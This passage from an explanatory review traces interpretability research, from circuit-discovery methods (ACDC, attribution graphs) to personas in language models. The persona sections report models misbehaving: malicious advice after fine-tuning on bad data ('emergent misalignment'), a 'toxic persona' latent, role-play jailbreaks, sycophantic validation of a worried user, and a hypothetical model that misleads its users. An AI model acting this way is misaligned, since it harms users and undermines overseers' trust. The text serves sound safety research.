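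The indirect-object circuit came within 0.46 of the model's score of 3.56, which makes it 87 percent faithful. Completeness is much harder to test, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads. When they searched for the most damaging sets, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original score. Every head passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1 percent.

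A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit did. It was therefore more faithful, but it was easier to prove incomplete.

The researchers did use this account to predict a weakness. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. After they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Mentioning John again instead had no such effect. The researchers conceded that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

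All their tests of the circuit left the MLPs intact. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could not do the task at all, so the 26 heads explain at most how attention contributes. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour.

### Circuits found by a program

Finding a circuit by hand took many patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found the same three steps in several such projects. Researchers chose a task with a dataset and a score, decided what would count as a node, and then patched until they removed everything unnecessary. The team's program, ACDC, automates the last step.

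ACDC starts with a graph of the whole model, in which nodes can be heads, MLPs or smaller parts. It works backwards from the output and tests one edge at a time, by replacing what passes along that edge with its value on an altered prompt. If H is the graph so far, ACDC deletes edge e for good when

$$D(M \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(M \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where D measures how far the graph's predictions are from the full model's, and τ is a threshold that the user sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

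One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Out of 32,000 edges, ACDC kept 68, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It also recovered all five types of component in their circuit. The team also reported that ACDC tended to miss negative heads, because these lower the score and removing them looks like an improvement. The results depended on the threshold, the measure of success and, in one case, the order in which the program tested edges.

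The comparison with earlier work was also imperfect because the human researchers might have included unnecessary edges or missed important ones. Conmy and colleagues had a more reliable standard for two tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly with its usual method, which replaces them with activations from altered prompts.

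The toy network shows why the order of testing can matter. If a program tests A first, removing A changes nothing, so the program deletes it and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Each circuit is faithful but incomplete, and the program doesn't indicate that it could have returned the other one.

ACDC runs the model again for every edge. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of every edge from two ordinary runs and one calculation of slopes:

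$$\text{effect of } e \approx \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_e}\,\left(h_e^{\text{clean}} - h_e^{\text{altered}}\right)$$

Here h is the value passed along the edge and s is the score. If the score rises by 2 for each unit of h, and h differs by 0.3 between the prompts, the estimated effect is 0.6. This method treats the relationship between h and s as a straight line, even when it is curved. The estimate would also be zero for both paths of the toy network, because a small change to either path leaves the answer the same.

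### Features as nodes, and a substitute model

The 2020 definition had allowed directions as nodes, but researchers had no good way to find enough of them until sparse autoencoders provided one. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) argued that heads and neurons have too many unrelated roles to be useful nodes, and built circuits from interpretable features instead. This let a person judge which parts of a classifier were irrelevant to its task, and removing those parts made the classifier generalise better. The team also ran the whole process without supervision and found thousands of circuits for behaviours that a program had picked out.

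An autoencoder rebuilds activations at one point in a model, but a circuit also includes the computation between points. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a "transcoder", which predicts an MLP's output from its input through a small number of active latents and can therefore replace the MLP. In their version, each latent takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained these transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They kept calling the latents "features" because they thought the word better described their role in the computation.

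When the largest transcoder replaced its MLPs, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong and easy ones, where it was more than 80 percent confident. To get closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues made a separate substitute for each prompt, adding whatever the transcoder had missed as "error" nodes and fixing the attention patterns at their original values. The substitute's output then matches the original's exactly, but it may still reach that output in a different way.

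They call the resulting circuit an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge from latent s to latent t has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where a is the activation of s on this prompt and w is the strength of the connection in the substitute. If t receives edges of 1.5 and −0.4, its input is 1.1, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so the researchers grouped similar latents by hand. No automatic grouping they tried was good enough.

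In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had a path from each of the last three words of the name to its initial in "DAG". When the researchers suppressed latents in the original model, the effects mostly agreed with the graph. But "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, probably because it affects the model's attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs.

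Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read the connections between latents for all inputs at once, as the 2021 work had done for tokens. Many of the strongest connections made no sense, because latents that are never active together can still have large weights between them. The team got clearer results after accounting for how often latents were active together, but this required data as well as weights.

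According to Knowledge Atlas, an online collection of notes on AI papers, the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about 25 percent of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly said that they "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

| Year | Nodes | Edges | How researchers find the circuit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Neurons or directions | Weights between adjacent layers | Reading weights and pictures | Any image |
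| 2021 | Tokens and attention heads | Paths through the residual stream | Multiplying out the weights | Any text, in tiny models |
| 2022 | Attention heads at particular tokens | One head's effect on another | Path patching by hand | One task |
| 2023 | Heads, MLPs or smaller parts | Everything one part passes to another | Automatic pruning | One task |
| 2024 | Features from sparse autoencoders | Causal effects between features | Automatic search | One behaviour |
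| 2025 | Latents of a substitute model | Activation times connection strength | Tracing back from an output, then pruning | One prompt |

The earlier meanings remained in use alongside the later ones. Barez and colleagues' definition allows both components and features as nodes, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) returned to neurons.

### Many circuits for one task

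In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested whether the problem in the toy network arises in networks that have learned their task. They trained small MLPs on logical functions and listed every possible explanation. They found many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. In a second study that year, they found that circuits from a gradient-based method changed markedly when they paraphrased the prompts.

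In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated what such differences mean in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They had the models continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, which mainly requires induction heads. They sorted the words into four bands by how common they were in the training text, added a mixed set, and ran ACDC three times on each of the five sets in each model, producing 75 circuits.

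The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 percent of the edges found in either, compared with 36.6 percent for two from different bands, a small but statistically reliable gap. A researcher with only one circuit per band could easily have concluded that the model handles rare and common words differently.

The researchers then tested each circuit on words from the other bands. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits brought 81 to 97 percent as much benefit in other bands as in their own. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most bands shared were alone enough to recover at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also made no reliable difference. The team concluded that ACDC had been picking different circuits from an interchangeable set.

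Their methods could detect a real difference. When they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, the same procedure correctly found two mechanisms. But their main result concerns one simple copying task, and a second task, on grammar, only partly supports it. Franco and colleagues reported in 2026 that different sentence templates for the indirect-object task produce different families of circuits, but did not test whether these families are interchangeable.

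Makou and colleagues also found a problem with how researchers usually measure faithfulness. Most studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the circuit leaves out. Keeping only the circuit's own connections lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. High scores on the usual test may therefore reflect a much larger circuit than the one reported.

One response is to keep only the parts of a circuit that stay the same when the examples change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a discovery method many times, each time after deleting a random share of the examples. They include a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and they leave out components whose status is unclear. If each example has probability p of being deleted, the decisions they keep are guaranteed, with high confidence, to survive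 any r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, r is 4. On language tasks, the certified circuits had up to 80 percent fewer edges and were at least as accurate. But a stable circuit need not be the only one. In the toy network, a program that always tests A first will return B however the examples change, so B would pass.

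Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models do a task by the same algorithm, without specifying the algorithm. They make variants of each model by changing components that seem irrelevant to the task, then check whether the activations of two models differ more than those of variants of the same model. A score of 1 means the models are indistinguishable by this test. On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method still relies on known circuits to decide which components are irrelevant, so any mistakes in those circuits carry over into the comparison.

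Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to find. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) did this with networks in which most weights are zero. Such a network has fewer possible edges, so there are fewer ways it could do the same thing. Sparse weights do not guarantee a unique circuit, though, since even the toy network, with only two paths, does not have one. They also do not help explain a model already trained in the ordinary way.

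### What the search for one circuit left out

When researchers look for a single subgraph per task, they can easily overlook some hypotheses, such as that the model combines many rough rules instead of using a general algorithm. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues proposed such a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic after studying individual neurons. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku is broadly consistent with this. One set of latents computes that the sum ends in 5, because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Others estimate that the sum is near 92, and the two results together favour 95.

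When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had kept the sum's rough size but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91, so the explanation is incomplete.

Earlier choices of task and node made this hypothesis less likely to come up. Wang and colleagues picked a task that a neat algorithm can solve, and Conmy and colleagues recommended clearly defined tasks because their circuits are easier to interpret. Researchers had traced the comparison in "1517 to 15" to late MLPs, but if a whole MLP is a single node, the circuit diagram looks the same whether the MLP contains one algorithm or a hundred heuristics. As with the weekday circle, testing the hypothesis also required a model better at arithmetic than GPT-2, the model researchers usually studied.

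ACDC also made it hard to see whether a model uses different circuits for different prompts. The program keeps or removes each edge for the whole dataset. If the model uses path A on half the prompts and path B on the other half, ACDC returns a circuit with both paths, just as it would if the model used both on every prompt. Attribution graphs avoid this problem because each describes one prompt, but researchers then have to work out which graphs show the same mechanism.

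Researchers took longest to investigate whether several circuits could be equally good, though they had no technical reason to wait. Wang and colleagues described a network with two parallel circuits in 2022, and three years later Méloux and colleagues needed only very small networks for their test. From 2023, researchers could have run ACDC repeatedly on different prompts. Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, or roughly a month on one GPU, and circuits in GPT-2 small alone would have taken much less.

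Makou and colleagues argue that writing about "the IOI circuit" (IOI stands for indirect object identification) can contribute to researchers overlooking other valid circuits. Yet Wang and colleagues wrote "a circuit" in their title and explained the problem themselves. The need for a benchmark seems to have contributed at least as much. Conmy and colleagues scored methods by how well they recovered published circuits, so a method that found a different but equally valid circuit would have scored lower.

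The indirect-object task is still popular for this reason. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly so that its results can be compared with known circuits. Language models have now learned the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account by GPT-5 that lists "the canonical heads" for the task and wrongly credits their discovery to Anthropic. An AI agent that appears to rediscover this circuit may therefore be recalling it from training.

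## From simulacra to personas, 2022 to 2026

Neurons, features and circuits are parts of a network. In September 2022 a writer using the name janus published an online essay, "Simulators", which gave names to two larger things, a language model as a whole and the characters that appear in the text it writes. By 2025 interpretability researchers were looking for such characters in models' activations and calling them "personas".

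### Why "agent" and "oracle" did not fit

The essay was about GPT, by which janus meant any transformer trained to predict the next token. Writers on the risks of advanced AI already had names for several kinds of system, some of them from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). janus thought that none of them suited GPT:

| Category | What such a system is for | Why it fits GPT badly |
|---|---|---|
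| Agent | Acting to reach a goal | GPT's text can pursue any goal or none, depending on the prompt |
| Oracle | Giving true answers | The likeliest continuation of a text is often false |
| Genie | Carrying out commands | Obeying instructions is only one of many patterns in text |
| Tool | Doing one particular job | Nobody trained GPT for a particular job other than prediction |

janus also argued that the lack of a better name was holding back thought about these systems. The word "agent" calls up a picture of what a more powerful agent would do, but no word did the same for a model that keeps getting better at predicting text, so people fell back on the old categories. According to janus, researchers tested GPT-3 with lists of questions and correct answers, as one would test an oracle, and so underestimated what it could do with other prompts.

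This is a strong claim about the effect of a missing word, and janus supported it mostly from personal experience. The essay also contains a counterexample. Soon after GPT-3 came out in 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents. He evidently had this idea without the word "simulator", though a name may have made it easier for others to build on.

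### A thief and a guard

Suppose a prompt opens a story in which a thief wants to steal a painting and a guard wants to stop her. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token:

$$x_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After a few hundred rounds, the thief in the text has cut a wire and the guard has noticed that a light is out. The same weights produced both characters' plans, so it makes little sense to ask whether the network wants the painting stolen.

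In janus's terms, the model is the simulator, and the thief and the guard are simulacra. The simulator is a rule that turns each state of the text into the next. The thief has a goal and can plan, but the rule doesn't favour either character. If the story moves to a café the next morning, both characters may vanish, and the same rule will continue the text with whoever is there.

janus compared the rule to the laws of physics. These govern a student who fails an exam as much as one who passes it, and nobody concludes that physics is bad at algebra. In the same way, a wrong answer from GPT-3 might belong to the character that the prompt has set up. If the story is about a schoolboy who has not done his homework, a wrong answer is a good prediction. This suggests an experiment, which is to keep the question fixed and vary who is supposed to be answering it.

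### Agent models, role play and "the void"

Jacob Andreas similarly argued in 2022 that inferring a writer's beliefs and aims helps a model predict text, because these affect what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a Claude model that had only been pre-trained, that is, trained to predict text. The model was given a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. To predict that, the model needed some record of what Linda believed and what David wanted.

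In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing a role. They gave the example of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and must stick to it. But a chatbot that says it has thought of an object may not have chosen one. If a user regenerates its final answer several times, it can name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues drew on janus's essay, so their account develops that essay's idea rather than independently confirming it.

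The blogger nostalgebraist applied the idea to the assistant character in a 2025 essay, "the void". One early way to get an assistant from a model that only predicts text was to show it fourteen sample conversations with a helpful "Assistant" and let it continue a fifteenth. In nostalgebraist's view, no such assistant existed yet, so the samples showed how the character talked but almost nothing else about it. The model had to guess the rest, partly from what people had written about AI.

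### What critics objected to

Some critics replied that a model can predict text without simulating anything. A web page might show a hash (a scrambled code computed from a password) followed by the password itself. Whoever made the page started with the password and computed the hash from it. Simulating that person would not help a model predict the password, because the simulation would have to start from the password. The model would need to undo the scrambling, which the person never did.

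Defenders answered that "simulation" referred only to how the text grows, one token at a time, and implied nothing about how the network chooses each token. Read this way, the idea still gives a useful rule of thumb for models that have only been pre-trained, which is to infer who would have written the text so far and expect the model to continue as that writer would. But it doesn't predict what interpretability researchers will find inside the network.

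Another problem was that "simulacrum" had no operational definition. In a later note, janus compared it to the word "thing". A person is a thing, and so are two people or part of a person. By that standard, the thief, the guard, the pair of them and the whole museum are all simulacra, so a researcher searching the activations for simulacra would not know how many to look for.

The essay also said little about training after pre-training. Companies then train a model on conversations and reward the answers they prefer, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. janus had argued that training on prediction does not reward a model for the effects of its text, since its output during training does not change its next input. That argument does not apply to reinforcement learning, and janus listed the effect of such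 methods as an open question.

### A persona as a difference of averages

"Persona" was easier to turn into a measurement, because people already describe characters by their traits, and one can ask a model to show a trait or not to. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues did this for traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. They started from a description of the trait, collected activations from responses that showed it and responses that did not, and subtracted one average from the other:

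$$v = \text{average with the trait} - \text{average without it}$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two evil responses give the activations (3, 5) and (5, 7), while two ordinary ones give (0, 3) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 6) and (1, 2). The persona vector is the difference between them, (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. Along this direction, the evil responses average 7.2 and the ordinary ones 2.2. A new response with activations (2, 4) scores 4.4, a little closer to the ordinary average. To steer the model towards evil, researchers add a multiple of (0.6, 0.8) to its activations as it generates text.

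Chen and colleagues found that adding these vectors did produce the traits. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the vectors could also be used to detect when further training had shifted a model's character, and Chen's team proposed steering during training to prevent such shifts. Marks and colleagues stress that prompts and training both shift a model along the same vectors, which suggests that they change its character through a shared mechanism.

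A difference of averages includes everything that separates the two sets of responses. When Chen and colleagues broke the "evil" vector down with a sparse autoencoder, they found latents for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Each vector also measures only one trait, while a character has many. The thief in the story might score high on greed and low on cruelty, and no single vector would identify her.

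### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also found a persona, though they had not asked a model to play one. Earlier that year, Jan Betley and colleagues had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called "emergent misalignment". Wang's team produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for ten ways to make money quickly.

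The team, at OpenAI, searched for the cause in four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on text of the kind GPT-4o first learned from.
2. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and find the 1,000 latents whose average activation rose most.
3. Steer the original model with each of these, and keep the ten that most strongly made it misbehave.
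4. Read the text that activates those ten.

The latent with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts designed to get round a model's safety training by giving it a role to play. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Increasing its activation made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and decreasing it suppressed the misbehaviour in the badly trained versions. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm.

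The team proposed that the model had learned many characters, including some villains, from the text it was first trained on. In their account, training a model to give bad advice strengthens a villain character because that is an easy way to make such advice more likely, and the villain's other habits then appear too. Some reasoning models that the team had rewarded for bad answers wrote in their reasoning that they were taking on a "bad boy persona".

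The latent's activation also gave early warning of misalignment, rising when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared once 25 percent of the health advice, or 75 percent of the code, was bad. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1 percent.

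The word "persona" makes the result sound simpler than it was. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more crimes but did not make it less accurate, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents did reduce its accuracy. Each badly trained model had its own mixture of faults, and no mixture matched the effect of a single latent. Wang and colleagues also knew in advance which misbehaviour to look for and had questions that brought it out, so their success doesn't show that the method would catch a fault nobody suspected.

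### The Assistant among 275 roles

Lu and colleagues asked where the ordinary assistant sits among the characters a model can play. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 275 roles, ranging from professional ones such as "reviewer" to "ghost" and "hive". Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions for each role, giving 1,200 answers per role. A second model removed the answers that were out of character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get the role's vector.

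They then looked for the directions along which these vectors differed most. The first was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant lay only 3 percent of the range away from the evaluators' end. On the other main directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

Lu and colleagues took this to mean that a model's characters differ mainly in how far they are from the Assistant. Their design may have contributed slightly to this result. They computed separate vectors for full role play and for answers in which the model took on a role while still calling itself an AI, so closeness to the Assistant was bound to vary within their sample.

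The rest of the work used a simpler direction called the Assistant Axis, which is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average for fully played roles. Steering a model away from the Assistant along this axis made it more likely to fully adopt a role. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model from Alibaba. With some steering it replied that it was born in São Paulo, and with more steering it began to preach.

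The axis also had an effect in models that had only been pre-trained. Lu and colleagues took it from the finished versions of Gemma and Llama and added it to the pre-trained versions. When completing phrases such as "My job is to", the models then wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often as people with a religious calling. This suggests that the direction already represented a helpful human before it came to represent an AI.

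Models also moved along the axis without being steered. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, they stayed near the Assistant's end, but they drifted away when a user talked about emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. The latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. In one conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about the user's state of mind, "You're not losing touch with reality."

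Distance from the Assistant is a limited guide to harm. An angel and a demon were about equally far away, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Still, answers close to the Assistant's end were very rarely harmful, so Lu and colleagues tried to keep models from straying too far, with a rule they called activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\ 0)$$

Here h is the activation vector, v is the axis scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum reading allowed. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 5, an activation vector of (1, 2) has a reading of 2.2, which is 2.8 below the minimum, so the rule adds 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8). This gives (2.68, 4.24), which has a reading of 5. The rule doesn't change a vector whose reading is already 7.

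Applying this rule in several layers at once cut harmful answers from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60 percent on prompts that used a role to get around their safety training, and left their scores on tests of ability about the same. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these same tests, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new ones. They also doubted that one straight line could capture everything about the Assistant.

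By this point "persona" had at least three measurable meanings: a trait for Chen and colleagues, a latent for Wang and colleagues, and the average of a role for Lu and colleagues. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) says the meaning "stays vague" and defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes. Under this definition, someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, if that persona and the situation together predict what they write. This is closer to what people mean by a character, but measuring it would require many situations.

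### The persona selection model

In February 2026 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic combined these ideas in what they called the persona selection model. On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, during pre-training. Post-training, the stage that turns the model into a product, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. They did not claim the idea was new, and listed janus, Andreas, Shanahan and nostalgebraist among those who had said it before.

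To predict what a piece of training will do, on this view, one asks what sort of character would have given that answer. Suppose the model treats the Assistant as 90 percent likely to be conscientious and 10 percent likely to be malicious. A conscientious programmer might write insecure code unasked 1 percent of the time, and a malicious one half the time. After one such example, the probability of malice is

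$$\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.01}\approx 0.85$$

If the user had asked for insecure code, both would have written it equally often, and the probability would still be 10 percent. This would explain why models trained on insecure code do not turn malicious if the prompts ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying with one praised for playing a bully in the school play. They think treating all later training as an update of this kind goes somewhat too far.

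Their other evidence comes from models' behaviour and internals. Claude sometimes writes "our ancestors" when explaining why people like sugar. Sparse autoencoders trained on a pre-trained model usually still work on that model after post-training. When researchers amplify latents that respond to sycophantic or secretive people in ordinary text, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or secretive too.

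Marks and colleagues warn that the internal evidence may be biased. What a model keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than what it learns later, in which case researchers would mostly find what the theory predicts. They call this a streetlight effect. The warning seems right, especially for persona vectors and role vectors, because a researcher who asks a model to play characters and averages the results will get vectors for characters.

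It is also unclear what would count against the theory. Models make mistakes no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 while doing much harder mathematics. Marks and colleagues argue that these mistakes reflect the model's limits as an author, just as a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who believes it too. That is plausible, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and odd behaviour is attributed to the model's limits, behaviour alone will rarely refute it.

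### Is anyone behind the mask?

The paper leaves open whether all of a model's goal-directed behaviour comes from its personas, and describes a range of views. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has aims of its own. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims of its own. In between, the model might have a simple mechanism that chooses between personas.

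In their example of such a mechanism, a company trains a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a knowledgeable character who lies, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. Which one it learns matters to interpretability, because in the second case the system misleads its users although no character in it is lying, and a probe for lying might well find nothing.

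An experiment by Marks and colleagues bears on this but does not settle it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model must work out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice. If it lands tails, the model must write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, Claude generally favoured the side that led to the task it preferred, while the pre-trained model it came from gave the two sides nearly even odds.

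The model was completing the user's text, so the Assistant's preferences had affected words that were not the Assistant's. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the finished model is still a pure predictor. But a shoggoth could have preferences like the Assistant's, and an operating system could let the Assistant's traits leak into other text, so the result is consistent with both accounts.

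Reinforcement learning could change the answer over time. Networks have learned to play chess and Go extremely well with no human examples, so their goal of winning cannot belong to a character learned from text. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give language models more opportunity to develop goals of this kind. They had not noticed their theory's predictions getting worse during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training.

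### Tests since February 2026

Several studies have since compared models before and after post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could read emotion from pre-trained models as well as from finished ones, and counted this as support for the persona selection model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took persona vectors from early in pre-training and found that they still steered the finished model. Both results fit the theory, but neither study could have found a goal that a model acquired only in post-training, because both tracked something already present before it.

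Other work suggests that post-training adds something new. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), post-trained models, unlike pre-trained ones, can detect when they are producing text themselves. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the Assistant with prompted roles. The roles moved further from the Assistant with each layer by adding a state of immersion and material specific to each role. The Assistant therefore looks more like a base for other characters than like one character among many.

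*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the toxic persona in four open models. Steering with single latents made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62 percent of the time. The team then searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination, much as Wang and colleagues would have expected. But related content was not enough to cause emergent misalignment. The structure of the responses or wording typical of a model also mattered, which is harder to explain if training works only through what an answer reveals about a character.

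The most direct challenge is *Story Imprinting* (2026), which trained models on short stories about humans and then tested the ordinary Assistant. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice, including 100 in which the adviser began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The Assistant then gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite.

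In another experiment, half the stories had a helpful character who started talking about bees when told not to do something, and half had a dismissive character who talked about crows instead. The team also trained models with the animals swapped, to make sure that bees were not just easier to learn. The Assistant picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 percent. When a prompt told the model to be dismissive, it showed the dismissive character's habit more often than the helpful one's.

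The team used the same method to find a trait of the Assistant that nobody had deliberately given it. They wrote stories with a blank for the name of a university and filled it with either a prestigious one, such as Yale, or a less prestigious one. GPT-4.1 adopted a habit from characters in the first group 49.6 percent of the time and from those in the second 21.7 percent of the time. The two groups came from the same stock of stories and differed only in the university's name, so the model apparently represents the Assistant as more like a graduate of a prestigious university.

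*Story Imprinting* argues that this complicates the persona selection model, because a story about two people is no evidence about who the Assistant is, and hardly any character in the original text can have had a habit of bringing up bees. It suggests instead that a model reuses what it learned in one situation when its internal state in another is similar enough. Stories about AIs had no clearly greater effect than stories about people. The results support the idea that the Assistant shares its representation with human characters, but they count against the stronger idea that training selects a ready-made character, since the Assistant can evidently inherit an arbitrary habit that researchers attach to a type of character.

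### How far the essay redirected research

There is some direct evidence that the simulator idea influenced what researchers looked for. Marks and colleagues credit it, among other sources. Lu and colleagues begin by describing a language model as something that plays characters, citing Shanahan, and then ask what the Assistant is and how reliably a model stays in character. Researchers would ask the second question only if they already thought of the Assistant as a part that the model plays.

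By contrast, Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent while trying to explain emergent misalignment. Their search ranked latents by how much they changed and what they did, and it would have returned the same latent without janus's writing. They used the idea of a simulated character at the fourth step, to describe what the latent represented. They also wrote that sparse autoencoders had helped them find it faster than simpler methods, so the tool deserves much of the credit for the discovery.

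The timing does not suggest a strong influence either. Almost three years passed between "Simulators" and the first persona vectors, although researchers could have subtracted average activations just as easily in 2023, when good open chat models were already available. Arditi had used the same subtraction in 2024 to find the refusal direction, before he worked on persona vectors. The discovery of emergent misalignment in 2025 gave AI companies a practical reason to care about a model's character. The change of word probably helped as well, because it is obvious how to set up an experiment on a trait but not on a simulacrum.

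That recipe also narrowed the question, because janus's simulacra had included scenes and processes as well as people. Marks and colleagues raise the possibility that a model might make the Assistant behave badly because that seems to fit the story, without any character intending it. A persona vector would not reveal this. Each of these averages is taken over one speaker's answers, so they also don't show how a model keeps the thief's aims separate from the guard's when both are in the same paragraph.

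## What counts as a mechanism, 2020 to 2026

A researcher can steer a model with a persona vector without knowing how the model produces the behaviour. An account of how it does so is usually called its mechanism. In 2000 the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined a mechanism fairly exactly as entities and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. In a heart, the entities include chambers and valves, the activities include contracting and opening, and the organisation includes the order in which these happen. Neither a list of the heart's parts nor a formula that predicts the pulse would be a mechanism.

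Mechanisms can also contain other mechanisms. A brain cell's firing may be a single step in an account of vision, but it has its own mechanism, in which channels in the cell's membrane open and close. Williams and colleagues conclude that neither level is more mechanistic than the other. On this view, a question about "the" mechanism of a behaviour makes little sense unless it names a level.

David Marr, who studied vision in the 1970s, proposed a different set of levels for describing a system. The first is what the system computes and why, the second is the representations and algorithm it uses, and the third is how its physical parts carry out the algorithm. A shop till and a person with an abacus both add prices, but they use different algorithms and different hardware. In a neural network, the weights and activations take the place of the hardware. Much of the disagreement about mechanisms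 in networks is about how to connect an algorithm to these weights and activations.

### Methods from the life sciences

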